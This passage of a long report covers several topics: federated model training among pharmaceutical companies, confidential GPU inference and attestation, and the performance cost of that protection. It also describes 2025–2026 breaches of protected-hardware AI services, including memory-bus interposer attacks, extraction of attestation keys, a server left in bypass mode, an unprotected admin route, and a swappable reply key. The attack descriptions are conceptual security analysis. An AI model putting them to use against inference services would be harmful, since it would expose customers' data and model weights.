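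Apheris, a Berlin company, coordinated the work for AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda. Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* reports that the five companies trained a shared model on 20,167 private structures and tested it on 1,056 others. The share of high-quality predictions of the interface between protein and molecule rose from 35.6% to 52.1%, and the share of molecules placed correctly rose from 28.9% to 46.8%. The shared model beat the best public model in the test by 10 or 11 percentage points on each measure.

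These gains are much larger than MELLODDY's, but they are measured against a different baseline. MELLODDY compared the shared model with what each company could do alone using its own private data. The OpenFold3 figures compare the shared model with public models that were not trained on any of the private structures, so they combine the benefit of private data with the benefit of collaborating. Apheris says that the shared model also beat every model trained on a single company's data, but its summary does not give the margin, which a company would need to know to decide whether to join. The test structures also came from the same five companies, which favours a model trained on their data.

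Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* reports that the companies used 80 H100 GPUs, 16 each, for close to a month. Each update was about two gigabytes and the network connections were slow, so the companies combined their updates after every ten training steps, unlike in MELLODDY. No company could begin the next round until the slowest had finished, so a 24-second delay at one company in each round would add 40 minutes over 100 rounds. During preparation, Apheris found a memory leak in the federated-learning software that would have threatened the run.

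To keep bad data out, the companies agreed on a common format and quality thresholds, and each checked its own structures locally. They settled discrepancies by discussion and by testing models at each site, because nobody could inspect all the data in one place. These are sensible precautions against mistakes, but a malicious company could falsely report that its checks had passed.

Apheris says it attacks the trained models to confirm that they do not reveal the companies' data. It describes its method of combining updates as "privacy-preserving" but does not say in either account whether its server can read a single company's update. A company thinking of joining should ask about this, given the 90% success rate in MELLODDY's analysis.

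It is also unclear how much the public will benefit. Amsen reported in April 2026 that the companies would train OpenFold3 to improve the public tool for everyone, but Apheris now states that the weights belong to the participating companies.

The companies were evidently satisfied enough to continue. Three of the five, together with AstraZeneca, are starting on a model that predicts how tightly molecules bind to proteins. AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson (through its subsidiary Janssen) both took part in MELLODDY, and their decision to train a shared model again is perhaps better evidence of the method's value than the scores are. Five other companies are running a pilot called FAITE for antibodies and other biological drugs.

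### Lilly's TuneLab and the case for open data

Eli Lilly's TuneLab has one company at the centre. *Lilly launches TuneLab, sharing AI drug-discovery models with biotechs* (Buntz, 2025) reports that selected small companies can run Lilly's models on their own computers. Lilly says the models reflect more than $1 billion worth of its research data. According to Drug Discovery News' *Eli Lilly's new AI platform could boost biotechs' productivity with a catch*, TuneLab started with 18 models and access is free, but each partner trains the models on its own data and sends the updates to Lilly, which combines and redistributes them.

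This suits a small company that could offer very little to a consortium like MELLODDY. It also gives Lilly two roles that MELLODDY kept separate. Lilly wants the improved models for its own drug research, and it controls how partners' updates are combined. If the system does not mask the updates, a partner has to trust Lilly, a much larger competitor, not to examine them. Lilly also takes a risk, since a partner that runs Lilly's models on its own machines may be able to copy them or learn about Lilly's data from them.

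More than 600 companies applied, and Lilly had accepted about 50 by April 2026, after interviews to assess the rigour of their science. This screening partly protects against bad data. Aliza Apple, who heads TuneLab, told Amsen that improving the models was "the entire premise" of the project, but Amsen's report gives no figures for how much they have improved.

Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca, who worked on MELLODDY, now wonders whether companies should generate new data together and publish them "instead of doing more complex federated learning". He told Amsen that the bottleneck is the diversity of the data. Companies mostly test molecules relevant to known diseases, and combining ten such collections does not fill the gaps they share. AstraZeneca has joined Ligand-AI, which is measuring how proteins interact with billions of small molecules and will publish the results. The team behind a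 similar project, OpenBind, hopes eventually to determine half a million structures with other facilities.

Open data do not need masking, and anyone can check them for errors. But companies will not publish molecules they hope to patent, so open projects can replace federated learning only for data that their owners are willing to publish.

### Letting each party keep its own model

Companies could also share answers instead of updates. In CaPC (confidential and private collaborative learning), a research design from 2021, each party trains and keeps its own model, which can be of any type. Suppose a company wants to know whether a molecule is toxic. It encrypts the molecule's fingerprint and sends it to nine other companies, which use their models to classify it without decrypting it. The parties then use MPC to count the votes and add random noise for differential privacy. If the count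 is six to three, the noise might turn it into 5.2 to 3.9, and the company learns only that "toxic" won. It can add this label to its training data.

The companies send no gradients that could be inverted, and a malicious company has only one vote. But every label requires an encrypted run of nine models, and each answer uses up some of the privacy that the noise provides, which limits the number of questions. The other companies must also have models that answer the same question, so the companies in MELLODDY could have voted on common safety tests, but hardly on the thousands of assays that only one of them had run.

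FlexOlmo, which the American research institute Ai2 introduced in 2025, applies a related idea to language models. Each data owner starts with the same public model and trains an additional block, called an expert, on its own text. The owners do not have to train at the same time or exchange updates. The experts are then combined into one model, in which a small component called a router selects which experts process each piece of text.

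An owner that decides to withdraw can have its expert removed, along with the influence of its data. A MELLODDY company could not have done this, because every company's data had affected the whole trunk. A harmful expert is also easier to find, since one can switch off the experts in turn and see when the problem disappears. The drawback is that each expert is trained on a single owner's data, without other owners' data to obscure it. Anyone who receives the expert's weights can search them for traces of that owner's text for as long as they like.

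## Confidential GPU services: how protected hardware works and what it costs

Confidential computing is meant to remove the need to trust a cloud provider the way the MELLODDY companies trusted Amazon. It also avoids the slow arithmetic of MPC and homomorphic encryption, because the model runs on unencrypted data inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

For a long time, TEEs existed only in CPUs (general-purpose processors), so they were little help with large models, which need GPUs. NVIDIA extended TEEs to GPUs in 2023 with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. The newer Blackwell generation includes the B200, the B300 and the RTX Pro 6000.

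### One request from start to finish

Suppose the second laboratory from the opening example wants a prediction for an unpatented sample, and the model runs on a cloud company's GPU server. The cloud company first starts a *confidential virtual machine*. The CPU encrypts this machine's memory with keys that the cloud company's software never holds. Intel's version of this technology is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

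As the machine starts, the CPU computes a hash of the software loaded into it. This hash, called the *measurement*, would be different if the cloud company had changed even one line of the software, for instance to save a copy of every prompt. Meanwhile, the GPU starts in its own confidential mode.

The CPU then signs an attestation containing the measurement, and the GPU signs one reporting its own state. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the GPU signs with a private key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip at the factory and never exposes to software or to the host.

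Before sending anything, the laboratory's computer must confirm that the signatures come from genuine chips, that the GPU is in confidential mode and that the measurement matches the software the laboratory expects. NVIDIA runs an online service that compares the evidence from both chips with known-good values. Phala's *Private Inference* describes a more independent check of the CPU's evidence. Phala sells access to models running in TEEs, and its customers' own software verifies Intel's signature and the measurement, so they do not have to rely on Phala for either check.

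The host could still replay an old attestation from before it changed the software, so the laboratory sends a new random number each time and the CPU includes it in what it signs. The host could also pass on a genuine attestation from an uncompromised machine while receiving the prompt on another one. To prevent this, the signed statement also covers the public key for the encrypted connection, and the matching private key exists only inside the confidential virtual machine. Phala's connections therefore end inside that machine and not at a load balancer (the computer that distributes incoming requests), where the host could read the prompts.

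The laboratory now sends its encrypted measurements, and the confidential virtual machine decrypts them. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's encrypted memory, so the CPU encrypts the measurements again and puts them in a *bounce buffer*, a staging area in ordinary memory that both chips can reach. The GPU copies them from there, decrypts them and runs the model. The answer returns by the same route, also encrypted, so the host can read only ciphertext in the buffer.

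Sources disagree on whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt the data in their own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* states that they do and that Hopper GPUs do not. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, and Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, both tested Blackwell GPUs and describe the memory as unencrypted, with access controls that keep the host out. The difference would matter mainly to someone worried about physical attacks on the chip.

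### Keeping the weights from the host

The model's owner can use the same steps to stop administrators and cloud staff from copying the weights, a risk that Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes.

The first laboratory would give the cloud company only an encrypted file of its weights and keep the key on its own server. When the confidential virtual machine starts, it sends its attestation to that server, which releases the key only if the measurement and the state of the GPU are as expected. If the cloud company starts an altered machine, the server withholds the key and the company cannot read the file. NVIDIA notes that this exchange normally happens once, at startup, so it does not slow down individual requests.

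Both laboratories can trust the same virtual machine with their secrets, but both have to accept the software running in it. The model's owner needs to know that the software never sends out the weights, and the data owner that it never sends prompts to the model's owner. They could both read the code or agree on an auditor to check it.

This arrangement can also help prevent the model swapping described at the beginning. The measured software can include a hash of the correct weights and load only weights that match it. A customer who has checked the software then knows which model answered, even if nobody could recognise a quantized version from its text.

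Models that need several GPUs are harder to protect. Hopper does not encrypt the links between GPUs, so one customer has to take the whole group. Blackwell encrypts the links, and the host can divide eight GPUs among several customers in groups of one, two or four. Yin and Wang ran two customers' virtual machines side by side this way, and each could see only its own two GPUs. But a customer's attestation does not cover the software that sets up the groups or the tables that route traffic between GPUs, so the customer still has to trust the host for these.

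### What an outsider can verify

An attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is harmless. If the approved program writes every prompt to a log, its attestation is still valid. Services therefore differ most in how much they let outsiders learn about the attested program.

Apple went furthest among the large companies with Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes the software image of every version it puts into service and records the image's measurement in a public log. A user's device sends requests only to servers whose software is in the log, so Apple would have to publish even a special version made to spy on one user. Researchers can examine the software that handles real requests, although much of it is available only in compiled form, which is hard to read.

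OpenPCC, from the startup Confident Security, is open-source software that applies Apple's approach and lets other companies run models of their choice. Its code is easier to inspect than Apple's, but a customer still has to confirm that a company's measurement comes from that code and not a modified copy.

Google's Private AI Compute, announced in 2025, runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips. Google had the security firm NCC Group review the system. An expert review helps people who can't examine the software themselves, but it covers only the version the experts saw.

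Apple and Google also design the chips that their services run on, so the company that users want protection from is also the company that vouches for the hardware. With NVIDIA and Intel chips, a dishonest operator would need the help of a separate chip maker or a way to break its protections. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* adds that users of such services, including Meta's Private Processing, have to trust network operators and abuse-monitoring systems as well. (Apple, for example, sends requests through another company's relay so that Apple does not learn the user's internet address.)

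In 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design paper on protecting both customers' data and Anthropic's weights, but because it is only a design, customers have no running system to attest. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a different kind of protection, EFS. According to *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, EFS stores customers' data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys and sends the results of automatic monitoring directly to them. This gives customers control over the data that remains after a request, which is separate from hiding the prompt while the model processes it.

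Cohere's Model Vault gives each customer an isolated set of servers that Cohere manages. This isolation keeps other customers out, but a customer would also need an attestation to rule out access by Cohere or its cloud company.

OpenAI introduced Private Inference on 29 September 2026 and began testing it with a small group of business customers on 25 November, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*. The service is still an early test version (alpha), and OpenAI has published neither a price nor a date for general release. OpenAI says that prompts and answers stay encrypted in isolated hardware and that others can verify the security. The value of that verification will depend on whether customers can inspect the software or only receive a measurement that OpenAI has approved.

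OpenAI also has to look for misuse without reading the prompts. Under its companion system, Private Safety Processing, an automatic review sends full alerts to the customer. OpenAI sees only an alert's category and severity unless the customer shares more, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*. The category and severity still leave the protected environment, so a customer would want to examine the program that produces them.

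A service like this might have prevented much of the Navier–Stokes dispute, if outsiders could have confirmed that its software kept no drafts. But the test is for business customers, so it does not yet help academics with personal subscriptions.

### Why computing is cheap and copying is expensive

Yin and Wang found that a B300 multiplied large matrices at 99.8% of normal speed in confidential mode. The slowdown is small because the GPU works on unencrypted data in its own memory.

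Copying data between the CPU and the GPU was about five times slower in confidential mode, at 11 gigabytes per second instead of 55. The CPU has to encrypt everything that goes into the bounce buffer, and copies have to queue. Normally, a program can save time by making many small copies at once. In confidential mode, the average time per copy was about 40 microseconds whether the program used one stream of copies or sixteen.

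Commands cross the same boundary. The CPU tells the GPU what to do through *kernel launches*, each of which starts one small program on the GPU. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured 3.45 microseconds per launch without protection and 15.7 with it on a single B200. A difference of 12 microseconds sounds trivial, but the serving software vLLM made about 185 launches each time it produced the next token for eight simultaneous requests:

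185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds.

With protection, the whole step took 6.8 milliseconds instead of 4.5, and the server's output fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second.

Software can avoid most of this overhead by recording a sequence of launches as a *CUDA graph*, which the CPU can start with one command. In a test program with 181 launches per step, protection made each step 2.4 times as long without a graph and only 1.04 times as long when one graph contained the whole step. Serving software often divides the work into many smaller graphs, as vLLM did here, so it saves less.

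Yin and Wang found a second cause in the way vLLM schedules its work. By default, vLLM copies finished tokens back to the CPU while it prepares the next step, so that the GPU doesn't have to wait. In confidential mode, the program can't continue until the copy is complete. The default setting normally saves about 3 milliseconds per step, but in confidential mode it adds about 4. Switching it off raised the protected server's output from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. An unprotected server produced 4,522 with the setting on and 4,153 with it off, so most of the remaining loss came from giving up the overlap. With the setting off on both servers, protection reduced output by only about 1%.

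The two explanations are compatible, since one concerns the number of commands and the other the wait for copies. Programmers can reduce both. NVIDIA has helped adapt two other serving programs, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM, so that a separate thread now waits for the copies.

Splitting a model across several GPUs adds a delay that is harder to remove. The GPUs exchange partial results in every layer, and Verma and Drean measured an extra 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange on Blackwell. The delay was almost the same on Hopper, which does not encrypt these links, so encryption is not the main cause. They suspect that bookkeeping in NVIDIA's closed firmware causes it. In confidential mode, Blackwell also can't use a shortcut in which the switch connecting the GPUs adds up their partial results. The switch is outside the protected area and must not receive unencrypted data, so the GPUs have to do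 the adding themselves.

A planned improvement called TDISP would remove the bounce buffer by letting the GPU exchange encrypted data directly with the confidential virtual machine. Chips, drivers and operating systems must all support it, and that support is not yet complete.

### Reconciling the measurements

Published figures for the output lost to GPU protection range from nothing to almost half. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the more optimistic figures, an overhead below 7% for most typical queries. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports more than twice that on the same generation of GPU. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger losses when several models took turns on one GPU.

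Here is what each group tested and who employs its members. The losses are reductions in throughput, the number of tokens or requests a server handles per second.

| Source | Measurer's employer | Hardware and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Phala (sells such services), Fudan University, io.net | one H100 or H200, three models, one request at a time | 0–7% on the H100, 2–9% on the H200 |
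| Wang and colleagues | Anonym, part of Mozilla | one H100, two models, 5 or 10 new requests per second | 15–17% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | University of Murcia, IBM Research | one H100, three models taking turns | 31–41% |
| Yin and Wang | Phala (sells such services) | B300, several models on vLLM | 13–27%, or 1% with few requests |
| NVIDIA | NVIDIA (sells the GPUs) | B300, one large model on adapted SGLang, 4–256 simultaneous requests | 1–7.5% |
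| Asad and Grunseid | Confidential.ai | four or eight B200s, one large model on adapted SGLang, 32 simultaneous requests | 1.5–3% with long answers, 14–15% with short ones |
| Verma and Drean | Tinfoil (sells such services) | eight B300s, one very large model on vLLM, 1–32 simultaneous requests | 30–48% |

Some of the disagreement comes only from calculating percentages differently. Wang and colleagues report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, dividing the difference by the protected server's output. Dividing by the unprotected output gives the losses of 15% and 17% in the table. Similarly, Martínez Ibarra and colleagues report that throughput was 45–70% higher without protection, which means that protection reduced throughput by 31–41%.

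The time each step takes explains much more. In the H100 tests by Zhu and colleagues, protection added roughly 0.6 milliseconds per token to both of the smaller models. That was 7% for a model taking 7.6 milliseconds per token and under 5% for one taking 14.3. The largest model showed no loss, but the group had compressed it to fit on one GPU and it took 400 milliseconds per token, so a delay of 0.6 milliseconds would have been too small to notice. The result is correct for that set-up but a poor guide to how a well-tuned large model would perform.

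For the same reason, protection can slow a faster GPU by a larger percentage. Yin and Wang found that one workload lost about 10% of its performance on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300. The B300 finished its calculations sooner, but the copies took as long as they did on the RTX Pro 6000.

The choice of software probably explains most of the gap between NVIDIA's small losses on Blackwell and the 13–27% that Yin and Wang found. NVIDIA used SGLang with its own improvements, while Yin and Wang used vLLM with its default settings. Asad and Grunseid saw the same contrast on single GPUs, where standard SGLang lost 34–39% with one model and an adapted version lost less than 1% with another. NVIDIA's headline figure of 98% of normal performance is somewhat flattering, since the average loss across the 14 settings in its own table is nearly 4%.

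Software may also explain the difference between the two Hopper studies, although Wang and colleagues did not trace the cause of their losses. Zhu and colleagues used a version of vLLM from 2024. When Yin and Wang tested a much newer version on an H200, it lost 11% with overlapping copies and about 1% without them.

The slowdown from protection also depends on load. A server that is often idle can absorb the extra delay, which is why Yin and Wang lost only 1.1% when they limited how quickly requests arrived. A server near its limit can suddenly fall behind. When Wang and colleagues tested the larger model with 32 simultaneous requests, users typically waited 20.8 seconds for the first token with protection and 2.9 seconds without it, because only the protected server had reached its limit. Wang and colleagues recommend starting with 15–25% spare capacity and then testing with real requests.

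The losses from swapping models have a separate cause: each swap sends the whole model through the bounce buffer. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues used three models of 16 to 27 gigabytes on a GPU that held one at a time. Once loaded, a model answered equally fast with and without protection. But because of the swaps, only about half the requests met a 40-second deadline with protection, compared with 70% without it. Much of this loss may be avoidable. Yin and Wang wrote a loader that prepares several protected channels in advance and uses them in parallel, which cut the loading time for a 59-gigabyte model from 287 seconds to 8.4.

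The table's figures from Phala and Tinfoil are more believable because both companies reported large losses for the kind of service they sell, although both also benefit from showing that they know how to reduce those losses. A greater weakness than these commercial interests is that many of the results, including most of Yin and Wang's on the B300, come from single runs, so they are good evidence of a 25% loss but not of a difference of one or two percentage points.

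An operator that loses 3% of its GPUs' output must buy about 3% more GPUs to make up for it, and one that loses 27% must buy 37% more. Both losses are tiny compared with the roughly 10,000-fold slowdown of homomorphic encryption.

Research groups may see some of the larger slowdowns, however, because they often swap models to compare them and may have only a few users at a time. Verma and Drean found that the time between tokens more than doubled for a single short request to a model on eight GPUs. Tools that examine a model's inner workings can prevent the use of CUDA graphs, and running without graphs added another 25 to 35 percentage points to vLLM's delays. Confidential mode also disables NVIDIA's detailed GPU profiling, because timing information could leak secrets. This makes it harder for programmers to find out why their code is slow.

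When a model is too large for one server, GPUs in different servers normally exchange data directly over the network. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this, so the data have to go through both servers' CPUs and bounce buffers. They did not measure how much time that adds.

### Private fine-tuning

A laboratory may also want to fine-tune a model on its own data. Workshop Labs, a startup, offers a private fine-tuning service called Silo. In any such service, the customer checks the attestation and then, instead of sending a prompt, releases the key that decrypts its training data. The confidential virtual machine trains the model. The new weights may contain traces of the training data, so they must stay inside the TEE or be encrypted with the customer's key before they leave.

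Verma and Drean worked with Workshop Labs to measure the overhead of training Kimi K2-Thinking, a very large open model, on several Hopper GPUs. The links between Hopper GPUs are unencrypted, which is a greater concern for training than for answering a few questions. GPUs that train a model together exchange gradients, and the MELLODDY team found that gradients can reveal the training data. Hopper blocks other customers from accessing the links, but somebody with physical access might be able to tap them.

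In their published training tests, on two other models, protection reduced throughput by 18% to 32%. The loss was larger for LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Throughput for Gemma 4 31B fell by 32% with LoRA and by 18% when training updated all the weights. LoRA involves less calculation per step but nearly as many commands and copies, so the fixed delays make up a larger share of the total time. The larger loss does not make LoRA the more expensive choice, because it needs less computing to begin with.

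Asad and Grunseid found that training steps took 11–13% longer on eight B200s. The slowdown was 24% with less precise numbers, which speed up the calculations but not the exchanges between GPUs. The two sets of results come from different models and software, so they do not show which GPU is better for private training.

The two laboratories could also fine-tune the first one's secret model on the second one's secret measurements, with each releasing its key to the same attested software. Neither could then safely let the other take the tuned model, because its weights would give the second laboratory a slightly altered copy of the original model and might reveal some of the measurements to the first. They would have to keep the tuned model in the TEE and query it there.

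## Breaches of protected-hardware services in 2025 and 2026

A TEE protects a secret model only if the chip's keys stay secret, the operator turns the protection on, the software inside keeps intruders out, and the messages to and from the TEE reveal nothing. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and attackers found systems that failed in each of these ways.

### Cheap circuit boards between the processor and the memory

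A server's memory is on modules separate from the processor, and a TEE encrypts protected data before the processor sends it to those modules. In 2025 two teams showed that an attacker can still exploit this traffic by inserting an *interposer*, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built a board for an attack they named Battering RAM. The board makes several memory addresses lead to the same physical location, which gives an attacker a second way to reach protected data. KU Leuven says the board costs less than 50 euros and the attack works on both Intel and AMD servers. According to Intel (2025), the attacker can read and change memory protected by SGX, an older Intel TEE that protects individual programs instead of whole virtual machines.

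WireTap, from a team at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only records the traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the interposer costs less than $1,000 to build from second-hand electronics. The team needed 45 minutes to extract the key a machine uses to sign its SGX attestations, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

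Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older kind of memory. In October 2025 the WireTap team disclosed a version for DDR5, the kind in current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of equipment for such an attack at around $170,000, but they again needed less than $1,000, plus tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines whose attestations rated them fully up to date. On AMD's Zen 5 server processors, they recovered a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine.

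*TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for limiting physical attacks, attributes much of what an attacker can learn by recording encrypted traffic to *deterministic* encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext until the encryption key changes. For example, if an address holds either "yes", which encrypts to 7F, or "no", which encrypts to C2, an attacker who has learned which is which can read every later answer at that address without breaking the encryption. A secret key can leak in a similar way if the program using it looks up different values in memory for different parts of the key.

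This weakness resulted from a tradeoff made to protect more memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's earlier version for personal computers avoided deterministic encryption but supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory. The server version supports a terabyte.

Another attack followed in September 2026. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an interposer, a board that costs under $200 and discards selected writes to DDR5 memory. If a program changes an entry from "allow" to "refuse" and the interposer discards the change, the processor still reads "allow". The processor does not detect this because the old entry decrypts correctly and the hardware does not check whether data are the latest version. The attacker must already control the server's software and needs brief physical access to insert the board.

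The researchers used this method to read the private memory of a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX. They also overwrote its launch measurement, so an altered machine could pass as an approved one.

### What a stolen attestation key allows

Anyone who holds a working attestation key can sign a false attestation for any computer. Suppose a criminal buys one suitable server, extracts its key and offers a cheap confidential GPU service. The second laboratory verifies the signature and the software measurement, then sends its data to an ordinary computer whose owner can read everything. The first laboratory's key server would also accept the attestation and release the key that decrypts the laboratory's model weights.

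Chuang and colleagues demonstrated most of this. They attacked dstack, software from Phala that runs ordinary programs in confidential virtual machines, and ran GPU work without protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation. They could present a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, so they did not have to extract a key from an NVIDIA chip.

One compromised server can therefore endanger customers who never use it. To prevent this, a customer would need to know which machine signed the attestation and where that machine is located, as well as what software it runs.

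### The chip makers' reply

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, because physical attacks fall outside what SEV-SNP is meant to stop. Intel gave the same reason for not planning a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for WireTap and Battering RAM, and says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the newer attack does not change its position. Intel says an optional integrity check on its newer server processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But it told the TEE.fail team that no software update could change how existing processors encrypt memory.

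Intel published this limit in 2021, but it is still a problem for customers who buy confidential computing because they do not trust the host. The host owns the building, and its staff can open the servers. KU Leuven names maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible ways an attacker could get access to a motherboard, and warns that the attack leaves no trace. A TEE can protect the two laboratories from another customer or a remote administrator, but not reliably from a cloud company willing to tamper with its own machines.

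*TEE Anchor* argues that guarded data centres resist these attacks better, which is true when the attacker is an outsider who would have to break in. Customers benefit only if they can confirm that their machine is in such a data centre. Intel says that a platform's owner can identify its machines by their certificates. Some services have begun to check where a TEE is located, or to accept only processors on a known list. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes one such effort, Proof of Cloud, which links a TEE to a cloud operator even if the operator offers no proof itself. It also found that Google Cloud's attestations for TDX and SEV-SNP machines contained no real endorsement from Google. These checks would expose the criminal with a server at home, but they rely on the cloud company to guard its hardware.

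*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The processor uses this secret to derive the keys that sign its attestations, so anyone who steals it could make an insecure machine appear fully updated. Because the attack uses only software, AMD cannot dismiss it as an out-of-scope physical attack. The result concerns one older generation of processors, though, and customers can refuse attestations from that generation.

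### Phala: protection left switched off

The attackers who broke into commercial TEE services in November 2026 used easier methods. Phala, which sells only TEE-based services, was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter removed after the canary tests. Miller reports that the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, a setting for testing the software without its normal protection. The attacker also had to get through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Miller concludes that a properly used TEE should have stopped the theft.

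Checking the attestation should catch this mistake, but most of Phala's traffic came through OpenRouter, a reseller. A reseller's customers normally connect to the reseller, so probably nobody checks the attestation if the reseller doesn't.

Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar problems, in which Phala software left in bypass mode handled real customers' traffic. Phala therefore had reason to look for other servers with the same setting.

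One of the three removed providers was a TEE company. Miller notes that such companies handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens OpenRouter processes each day, so they are overrepresented among the removed providers. One case is too few to show that TEE services are generally less safe than others, but it does show that a company can sell protected-hardware services without using the hardware.

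Phala had suffered a separate breach in June, through the system customers use to manage their virtual machines. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) says that an attacker used a bug in this system to change other customers' machines. According to Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026), the attacker added a script that may have read settings after the machines decrypted them. Customers often keep passwords in such settings, and Phala told those affected to replace their secrets and machines. It fixed the bug, reversed the changes and banned the accounts involved.

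An attestation reveals such a change only if the measurement covers what changed. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that an attestation usually covers only what the hardware measures when a virtual machine starts. In the company's own system, two completely different sets of programs that start later on the same machine have the same attestation. Confidential AI therefore had to build a separate way to identify each program before giving it a secret.

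### NEAR AI: an unlocked door in the approved software

Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker ran malicious code inside a working TEE at NEAR AI, another seller of private inference. The company ran its models with SGLang, which has several administrative routes, or web addresses that accept commands. One of them, for updating a model's weights, can run code contained in the data it receives. Administrators are supposed to protect these routes with a password, but Miller found that NEAR AI had never set one. Only the company's proxy, a program that filters incoming requests, kept outsiders away, and a bug in the proxy let the attacker's request reach an administrative route.

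NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that on 8 November the attacker could have seen requests while the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. The attacker moved from that server to other systems and downloaded account details of about 100 users. The attacker also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents, which were running on an older system outside the TEE. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had opened stored conversations or file uploads from its discontinued Private Chat service.

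A customer who checked the attestation on 8 November could have received a genuine one, because the approved version of SGLang had started on a genuine chip. The measurement is taken at launch, so code that an attacker adds later does not change it, and the missing password was part of the configuration that NEAR AI had chosen. Customers would have had to find the flaws themselves, or trust someone who had looked for them, to learn that the approved software was unsafe.

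NEAR AI quickly replaced its credentials, installed a fix on all its inference servers and contacted the affected users. It also promised to examine the inference software and surrounding services as rigorously as the TEE. However, its report attributes the break-in to a vulnerability in SGLang and does not mention the missing password or the bug in NEAR AI's own proxy. Disclosing the missing password would have helped other companies that use SGLang, because they could have made the same mistake.

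### Venice: a reply key that anyone on the way could replace

Venice resells access to models in other companies' TEEs and advertises end-to-end encryption, meaning that only the customer and the TEE should be able to read the conversation. The customer's software encrypts the prompt for the TEE and supplies a public key, which the TEE uses to encrypt the answer.

KTibow, a security researcher, found that this second key travels outside the encryption, in a part of the message that Venice's server rewrites for every request. Anyone who controls that server could substitute their own key. The TEE would then encrypt the answer with that key, and the attacker could read it, re-encrypt it with the customer's key and pass it on, so the customer would see a normal answer. In a post that Miller reproduces, KTibow adds that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction to repeat the earlier conversation,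 which would expose the prompts too.

KTibow showed what an insider or intruder could do, but did not show that anyone had done it. The attack could succeed even if the chip, the attestation and the encryption all worked as designed. If the customer's software put its key inside the encrypted prompt, Venice's server could not replace the key without discarding the prompt. NEAR AI designed the message format and Phala kept it for older connections, so other services that use the format could have the same weakness.

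### What the size and timing of messages reveal

Even correctly encrypted messages have a visible size. The usual encryption for internet connections adds a fixed amount to a message's length, so a longer answer produces a longer ciphertext. Suppose the second laboratory asks whether a compound is stable, and the model answers "stable" or "unstable". Anyone watching the connection could tell which answer the laboratory received, because "unstable" is two letters longer.

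Longer answers reveal less about any single word but give an observer more to measure. Chat services usually send an answer a few tokens at a time, and an observer can record the size of each piece and the time between pieces. The observer could send many known questions to the same model and use the recordings to train a classifier that recognises the topic of a stranger's conversation. Reconstructing the exact text would be much harder, but a laboratory working on an unpatented compound may want to hide even the topic.

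This requires no access to the server, so a network operator could do it as easily as the host. The host could also measure how much encrypted data passes between the CPU and the GPU.

A service can hide the sizes by *padding* its messages with meaningless data. If every piece is 64 bytes long, "stable" and "unstable" look the same, but the service sends at least eight times as many bytes as the words need. To hide the timing, it can send pieces at fixed intervals or wait until the answer is complete, which makes the service feel slower. The best place for this code is inside the TEE, where customers can use attestation to confirm that it is there.

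### Volunteer reviewers and professional audits

NEAR AI publishes its code and settings, so outsiders had a fair chance of finding its flaw first. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, reviewed every version of NEAR AI's software from July onwards, dozens in all. It noted in August that SGLang's control routes required no password, and in September that only the proxy kept outside requests from reaching those routes. It missed that one route could run code and that the proxy could let an outside request through.

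Four volunteer reviews of Venice's system had missed the key problem since March. Miller wrote one of them, and Juraj Bednar, a Slovak hackerspace founder, wrote two.

The usual method of review may explain some of these failures. According to Miller, reviewers collect the attestation evidence and look for anything the host could change without the change appearing in the attestation. This works well for catching a provider that secretly replaces its software, but it is less likely to expose NEAR AI's problem, because the published software was itself unsafe. Venice's weak point was in a message that passed through a server outside the TEE, so a reviewer could find nothing wrong with the protected machine and still miss it.

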